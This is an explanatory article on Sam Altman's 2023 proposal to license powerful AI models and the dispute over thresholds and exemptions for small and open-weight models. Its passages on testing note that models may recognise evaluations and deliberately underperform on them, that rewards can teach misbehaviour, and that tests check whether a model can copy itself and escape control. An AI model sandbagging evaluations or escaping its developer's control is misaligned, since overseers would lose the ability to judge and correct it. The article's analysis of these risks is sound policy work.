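# Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to license powerful AI models, and the dispute over exempting small and open ones

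## What did Sam Altman propose to the Senate in May 2023?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the United States Senate to regulate the AI industry. He proposed that a new federal agency license the most capable models and leave startups, researchers and open-source projects working on weaker models largely free of its rules. People have since argued about where to draw the line between the two groups and whether anyone can measure it, whether small and open models deserve an exemption, and whether the plan would have served the public or OpenAI.

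Altman testified before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than six months earlier, and GPT-4, its most advanced model, in March. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified with him, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of the methods behind systems like ChatGPT. Senators of both parties regretted how Congress had handled social media and did not want to handle AI the same way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official print of the hearing, records Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, saying he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

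In this debate, a license is a government permission that a developer must hold to build or release a model, and that the government can withdraw. Licensing may include pre-release approval, which means a government body must agree before a model is released. A scheme that licenses only some models needs a threshold to decide which ones. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as help a person make a biological weapon. A compute threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time.

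An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. Most people at the hearing loosely called these models "open source". Altman (2023) told the senators in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, that OpenAI shared the weights of its best models only with Microsoft, its partner and investor, and gave everyone else access through its own services.

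### The proposal at the hearing

Altman spent one sentence of his opening statement on licensing. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that one option for the government was to set licensing and testing rules for anyone who builds or releases a model above "a threshold of capabilities". He gave the rest of his proposal in answer to questions. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency issuing the license should be able to take it away.

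The fullest version came when John Kennedy, another Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would do three things:

- Form a new agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforces safety standards and can revoke the license.
- Write those standards as dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. A model would have to pass them before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
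- Require audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, who would say whether the model met the stated thresholds.

This amounts to a form of pre-release approval, although Altman did not say who would decide whether a model had passed. He was also unclear about when the rules would apply. He spoke to Kennedy of tests before deployment. Later, when Josh Hawley asked him about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4, Altman said that audits and "safety standards that a model needs to pass before training" were what mattered. He did not say what a license to train would be based on. The model would not exist yet and could not be tested, so the license would have to be based on something else, perhaps the developer's security or the behavior of its previous model.

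Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a general tool, with uses such as making a fake picture of Donald Trump under arrest. Altman answered that a labeling rule would deal with fake pictures, and that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted licensing as models approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this might take a long time. On that answer, his proposal would not have required a license for any model then on the market, including GPT-4.

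Jon Ossoff then pointed out that a law has to define what it regulates. Altman said the easiest threshold would be an amount of compute, though he was not sure it was the best one, and said it would have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, "harder to do, but I think more accurate", and left the choice of capabilities to Congress. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he first asked to reply later in writing, then offered two off the cuff: a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" a person's behavior or beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

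The first example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Hirono. Earlier that morning, when Hawley asked about elections, Altman had said that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. Marcus had told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If a model needs a license because it can influence what a person believes, then GPT-4 arguably needed one already. Altman may have meant only highly persuasive models, but he didn't say how persuasive a model would have to be. The biological example is clearer, since "novel" at least excludes a model that only repeats what is in textbooks.

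### What the exemption covered

Altman proposed a limited exemption for smaller developers and less capable models. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale. Less capable models could go ahead under "a different framework", though there "still may need to be some rules there". When Peter Welch later asked what dangers a new agency might bring, Altman said he worried that it would slow American industry and let China get ahead. He also worried that it would impose requirements on small developers that only a company like OpenAI could meet, so he said the pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead. But he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that small developers would still need to "comply with things", because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

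Altman did not distinguish between small companies, small models and open models. Read strictly, his proposal made capability alone determine whether a model needed a license. A startup that trained a model above the threshold would need one, and so would a group that wanted to publish such a model's weights. In 2023 the distinction seemed to matter little in practice because, as Altman told Cory Booker, only a small number of companies could train true frontier models, "just because of the resources required". If small companies became able to train them too, exempting those companies would conflict with licensing all highly capable models.

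### How the written versions differ

Altman put the idea in writing three times, with different wording each time. The first was his written testimony. The second was OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a 22 May post by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The third was *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), his 22 June reply to the senators' follow-up questions.

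| Version | What governments would require | Of which models | Below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, 16 May | License, safety tests, independent audits | Above a capability threshold, on the way to AGI | "A different framework", with some rules |
| Altman, written testimony | "Licensing or registration", plus incentives to comply | Above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" | No exemption named |
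| OpenAI, post of 22 May | International inspections, audits, limits on deployment | Above a capability or compute threshold, with superintelligence in view | No licenses or audits |
| Altman, written answers of 22 June | "Registration, disclosure, and licensing" | Future models likely to exceed those already shown to be safe | Smaller firms to escape undue burdens, by means left open |

The written testimony asked for licensing or registration. Registration would let the government know that a model exists, but only licensing would let it refuse permission. Congress could therefore have met Altman's written request with a register that had no power to stop anything, though this would not have matched what he agreed to when Graham questioned him. The testimony also proposed that a wide range of experts and organizations, not just the agency, develop and update the safety standards.

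By June, Altman had changed the "or" in his proposal to "and". He now compared licensing to the rules for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that license holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. Kennedy had asked him for a specific list of the tests a model must pass. Altman sent the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks, and described how the company made its own decisions. OpenAI tested wholly new models more extensively than small changes. A safety board reviewed models that seemed likely to have much greater or more novel abilities, often because OpenAI had used far more compute to train them. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as a refusal rate for a category of risk. At other times it judged that its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable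 point.

The reply was candid, but it did not list tests with pass marks, which an agency would have needed on its first day. It also shows that OpenAI used compute as a warning sign internally, while Altman preferred a capability threshold for the law. Some of the testing already existed. Before GPT-4's release, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had done what Altman described as a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions.

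The May post is about superintelligence, a more distant prospect that OpenAI defines as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect any effort above the threshold, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Tracking compute and energy use would help make it workable. The authority should focus on existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe for all humanity, and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

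Companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The three men judged the risks of existing systems to be "commensurate with other Internet technologies". This does not contradict what Altman had told Welch six days earlier, because ordinary rules could still apply to weaker models. But the post has a different emphasis, and it does not mention that Altman, its lead author, thought small models could do great harm.

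The capability threshold also changed. The June wording could have covered OpenAI's next model, if that model was likely to surpass GPT-4. At the hearing, the threshold was somewhere on the path to AGI, and in the post it seems to be higher still. A legislator could have cited Altman in support of a law written for the following year's models or one written for the following decade's.

None of the four versions contains a compute figure, a named test or a score. None specifies who would decide that a model had crossed the threshold, or how anyone would know before training it. The only detail about the lighter rules for everyone else is Altman's remark that small developers must "comply with things". In June, Altman acknowledged some of these gaps when he listed "precisely how to define such models" and the protection of smaller firms among the open questions. It would be unfair to expect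 statutory language from a witness, but the exemption depended on the threshold and so could be no clearer than the threshold was.

### What the other witnesses wanted

Montgomery and Marcus would have used different criteria from Altman's to decide when to regulate AI. For example, Altman's plan did not require a license for ChatGPT. Marcus would have had outside reviewers examine it before it reached a mass audience, and Montgomery would have based the rules on what people used it for.

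Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an airplane, though the rules for those products don't depend on the wrench. She wanted Congress to practice "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, clear guidance on which uses count as high-risk, disclosure to people dealing with an AI, and impact assessments for systems that affect things like credit or employment. She called regulating the technology apart from its application "a serious error". Her approach reverses Altman's exemption, because a tiny model that screens job applicants would face the full rules while an enormous one that drafts emails would face very few.

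Montgomery softened her position under questioning. When Graham asked whether such tools should need a license, she told the Senate Judiciary Committee "some of them, potentially, yes", and she agreed with Booker that one could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. A week later she opposed a new regulator in an opinion piece for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She argued that it would take years to build and would know nothing about railroads or cars, and that Congress should make "every agency an AI agency", advised by a center of expertise with no power to regulate. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she added that federal law should override state laws on the same concerns and that existing liability law was mostly sufficient.

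Hirono had already raised the main difficulty with her. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its maker cannot classify it by use in advance. Rules about use work well when an already regulated bank or employer deploys the system. They are much less effective against an unknown person who uses a general model to design a pathogen, which was one of the cases Altman wanted licenses for.

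Marcus supported both a license and an agency, and wanted them sooner. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI needed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to medicines. He said that if a company releases something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The agency he proposed would monitor products after release and could recall them. He agreed with Altman about the burden on small developers and also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate.

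In June, Marcus (2023) set out the procedure in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large deployment would submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small deployments for research would need little more than "simple registration". He also wanted to license and watermark every deployed generative system so that people could trace harms back to a maker, which is a different purpose for licensing from the one Altman had in mind.

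Marcus draws the line by the number of people a system reaches. A company that runs its model as a service can count its users and hold a release at a million while reviewers look for problems, but a user count is less useful for software that spreads by copying. Marcus's example of a frightening product was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model reach the internet and work with source code. Outside developers built it within weeks of an OpenAI release. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an external agency should have asked for reassurance about its cybersecurity risks before anyone released it.

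## Where should the threshold lie, and can it be measured?

Altman told Ossoff that compute was the easiest threshold to use and capability the more accurate one. Lawmakers who have since set thresholds mostly started with compute, which a developer can calculate before it has a model to test.

### Counting operations

A single multiplication gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

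For each token, or word fragment, that a model learns from, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25. Meta released open-weight models of about these sizes in its Llama 3 family in 2024.

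| Law | Compute threshold | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Below | Below |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Below | Above |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Below | Below |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Below | Below |

None of these thresholds triggers a licensing requirement. The executive order made developers report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government, and it set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the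 threshold as posing systemic risk.

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety information. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. New York's act also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI cites both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of an emerging consensus. But Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's latest proposal, that the existing state laws and voluntary codes "do not share definitions, thresholds, or reporting formats".

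### Why a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and then fitted a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

As algorithms improve, developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. If k is the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, and Δb is the yearly rise in algorithmic quality, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168, from three families of Llama models, and Δb at 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6.

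At that rate, the compute needed for a capability that took 10^26 operations falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 after a year, drops below the European threshold after roughly 15 months, and reaches about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. That last figure is less than half the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, which none of the four laws would have covered.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50, mostly because the Llama families yield different slopes. A factor of 1 would mean no change, while a factor of 50 would reduce the compute needed for the capability from 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^24 in a single year. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that it may not, because many improvements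 help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If that pattern is common, the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall quickly from 10^26 operations, then more slowly as it approaches what small developers can afford.

In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the best evidence so far that the legal threshold is out of date. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might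 stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line. According to the same thread, the figure includes training after the initial run, so Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving that training out.

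According to McCandlish, people generally overestimate how much it takes to train Claude models, and laboratories usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. A regulator that relied on public estimates could therefore badly misjudge where a model falls relative to the threshold, so it needs the power to demand the developer's records.

Anthropic wants a lower threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said the company had regarded 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He added that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

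David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden the wrong companies. He said the leading models were near 10^27, about 100 times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, since a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. Sacks has a stronger argument about the future. In October he had warned that an Anthropic-written bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, ordinary startups will train models above any fixed threshold, while better algorithms will let models with dangerous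 capabilities fall below it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those dangerous models, but it would also cover more startups.

### Compute as a filter, and two alternatives

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. It does not claim that compute measures danger. Compute is easy to calculate and hard to reduce without losing performance. It is also known before training ends, so an agency can base a license to train on how much compute the developer plans to use. Altman's proposal lacked such a basis.

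Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, responded to this line of thinking the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, that small models kept outperforming larger ones, and that techniques applied after training could improve performance substantially. The 2026 figures support her on each point. They also weaken the case for using compute as a filter, because a regulator who uses it to choose which models to examine will never examine those below the threshold. If regulators do use a filter, they should set it low and make the first check easy enough that it places little burden on developers of harmless models.

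In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, so a limit based on it should go out of date more slowly.

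Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of a limit on loss and listed its drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. A limit could even restrict the less capable of two models. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit set between them would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, although o3 scores higher on the index (149 against 137).

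机器之心 also reports Kaplan's argument that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could adjust the end of pretraining so that the loss looks worse without weakening the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company could look worse on a capability index only by spoiling its product or lying. Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

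Other proposals would base the threshold on the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI development. SB 53's revenue test is a step in that direction. Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would cover a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If Congress kept such a test in the bill, it would answer much of Sacks's objection, because a startup could train a model above 10^25 and stay exempt until it grew.

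A company test also better suits the way developers now use compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data rather than one huge run. For a related reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output, from their efficiency estimate. The compute of the final run doesn't include the compute used to create the stronger model. A company's total budget includes all of these uses.

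*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that a company spends on improving capabilities. The proposal is meant to slow progress, not to license models, but it shows that measuring this compute requires someone to decide which work counts. Companies will have reasons to describe capability research as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that includes too much over one that includes too little.

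The drawback of all these company tests is that they exempt a small firm with a very capable model, which would have needed a license under Altman's proposal.

### Testing for a dangerous capability

Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense in time, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Setting one takes four steps:

1. Choose a harm, such as a biological attack by people without specialist training.
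2. Build a test that stands in for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices carry out a simulation of the core steps of an attack. Some have access to the model and others don't, and the difference in their success rates is the model's contribution.
3. Draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools and time to reason, and train or switch off its habit of refusing.
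4. Set a pass mark, above which the model needs a license or may not go on sale.

The fourth step involves a judgment that no experiment can supply. If the model doubles the novices' success rate from 1% to 2%, that may be tolerable, but if it doubles the rate from 30% to 60%, it probably isn't. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those thresholds are clear, but no test measures the harm directly. An evaluator would have to estimate how many people might try an attack, how many would succeed with the model's help and how many would have succeeded anyway.

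Tests most easily give false comfort at the third step. Outside testers often have a few weeks and limited access, while users have months and share their tricks. Test scores also leave much room for dispute. In the comparisons Anthropic published with Kaplan's article, its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the company's capability index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. If a law set the threshold at 178, Fable would need a license and Astra would not, possibly only because of the difference in setup.

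A test result can also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing it uses to answer, and that these conditions often differ from those in real use. A model that fails a task in March may manage it in June with the same parameters but better tools or longer reasoning. A license based on a single test would need an expiry date or a rule about which changes require retesting.

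Altman proposed testing models before deployment, but developers use their strongest models internally first, and a threshold that applies only at release would not cover that use. The best internal model that Anthropic disclosed for November scores 186.3 on the company's index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2.

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in an evaluation. This doesn't prove that they changed their behavior, but a model that recognizes a dangerous-capability evaluation could deliberately do badly on it. Anthropic has the same problem with its own automated audits. Fable 5.2 misbehaves least of four recent Claude models in those audits, but Kaplan acknowledges that it is also the most aware of being tested.

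All these problems make a negative result less reliable. If a model helps novices complete the simulated attack, the evaluator has solid evidence of a dangerous capability, but if it doesn't, the model may lack the capability or the testers may have missed it. Altman's plan relied on the weaker inference, since a model would pass if it showed no dangerous capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

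### Altman's own examples

Altman told Ossoff that a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" people should need a license. Whether a model meets that threshold depends on which experiment a regulator uses.

One experiment might compare a model with professional canvassers by counting the donations each raises. This would measure what people do, not just what they say in a survey. If the threshold were set at human expert performance, a model that raised more than the canvassers would need a license.

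Another experiment might test something closer to manipulation. For several weeks, a chatbot would covertly argue against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group would have a single, openly persuasive conversation with the same model. In a hypothetical result, the covert campaign might move opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 20.

Altman's three verbs cover both open persuasion and hidden influence. Suppose Congress required a license for any model that can shift political opinion by five points. The open conversation shifted it by 20 points and the covert campaign by one. A regulator worried about persuasion in general would have to require a license for the model. One worried about hidden influence on elections could reasonably conclude that the danger was small, although one point may still decide a close vote, and a pushier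 chatbot might have a larger effect.

His biological example has the same weakness. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. Acting on that uncertainty is sensible for a company, but it is hard to write such a rule into a license. In one trial, described in the model's system card, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial did not test what Altman had described, which was help with creating *novel* agents. A model could help someone acquire a known pathogen but not design a new one, or an agency might have a good test for the first kind of help and none for the second.

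### OpenAI's 2026 thresholds

OpenAI returned to the question in June 2026 with a blueprint for federal law. It would require government evaluation of "the most capable" models before release, and periodic outside assessments of developers above "specified capability thresholds", but it doesn't say what those thresholds are. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision and found that the blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" either, although its rules for evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term.

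The blueprint names four main areas of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan finds that there is no accepted way to measure the last two. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to develop the methods later with the companies whose models it will measure. Some cooperation is unavoidable because those companies have most of the expertise. But as Khan puts it, whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous". Khan wants CAISI to keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have independent experts validate them.

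Congress can reasonably leave technical details to an agency, which can revise them faster than Congress can amend a law. But OpenAI also promises not to create unnecessary barriers for startups and researchers. Khan calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered", because a startup that grows into the frontier tier would then have to pay for audits and evaluations. The number of startups facing those costs would depend on the threshold, which nobody has written down.

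## Should small and open models be exempt?

A law can exempt all models below a capability threshold, whether or not their weights are public, or it can exempt open-weight models however capable they are. Altman proposed the first kind of exemption.

In August 2026 the White House reportedly chose to exempt open models as a category. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people who said the administration's voluntary cybersecurity testing would not apply to these models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an open model might still face review later if its capabilities jumped. As Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not released the framework by mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not check which models it covers.

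While open models were weak, both exemptions covered them. The choice matters once an open model crosses the threshold.

### The case for an exemption

Much of the cost of a license doesn't depend on a company's size. If an audit costs $500,000, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on the audit, while a startup with $1 million spends half. A university group or a volunteer project may have no revenue, and might stop publishing models.

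Businesses and some safety researchers would also lose out without open models. Businesses can run an open model on their own machines, keep their data private and go on using it whatever its developer does. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives some of the institute's own work as an example.

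These benefits would not justify exempting a model that helped people cause mass deaths. Supporters therefore also argue that weaker models add little danger, because people can already do similar harm with search engines, textbooks and existing software. This claim depends on a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what is already possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that existing research was insufficient to establish it for most kinds of misuse.

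For a single kind of attack, a rough formula is:

marginal risk = (attempts with the model × success rate with it − attempts without × success rate without) × harm per success

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and 1% succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 2%, but it also makes the attack look easier, so 300 people try. The expected number of successes rises from one to six. An experiment that measured only the success rate would show a doubling, even though expected successes rose sixfold.

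The result also depends on the baseline. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and added at most a little to the biological capabilities of existing open models. That is good evidence for releasing gpt-oss. But if every developer compares its model only with the last open release, many small increases in capability can each pass the test and add up to a large one. A closed model is also a poor baseline, because its developer can watch for misuse and ban the user.

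### SB 1047 and danger below the threshold

California's SB 1047 would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered modified versions on which another developer spent $10 million or more. A startup could therefore have spent $9 million modifying an open model without being covered.

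Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He told the state senate that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting.

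Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, and his first objection is a reason to regulate more models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Still, he was right that a model's size doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is.

A narrow model can do advanced biological design even if its training compute is far below all the general thresholds. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used the open-weight Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 1, one of these models, took roughly 10^22 operations to train, about a ten-thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. The experiment does not show that Evo is dangerous. The viruses do not infect people,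 and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

General models can now be trained with less compute too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, just over a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4. Kimi scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Better algorithms explain some gains like this, and training on a stronger model's outputs can explain others.

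A developer can also make an existing model more dangerous by training it further. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It said that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A law that assessed only the base model would have treated the two versions as equally dangerous.

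GLM-5.3 and Kimi K2.5 are not small in the ordinary sense, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that even models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. An exemption for small models may therefore be safe when a law passes but unsafe two years later.

### How far open models trail

AISI compared open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. CAISI, which tests models for the American government, reached similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

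| Tester | Capability | Open models | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Most capable from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show a steady trend, but in all of them open models lagged the best closed models by less than a year. Defenders with access to those closed models can use that time to find and repair weaknesses.

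When the frontier moves quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks involving known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the American models gained full control of the target about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did.

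Public benchmarks can also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test, against 90% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

A model that is behind can still do harm. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Open models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time.

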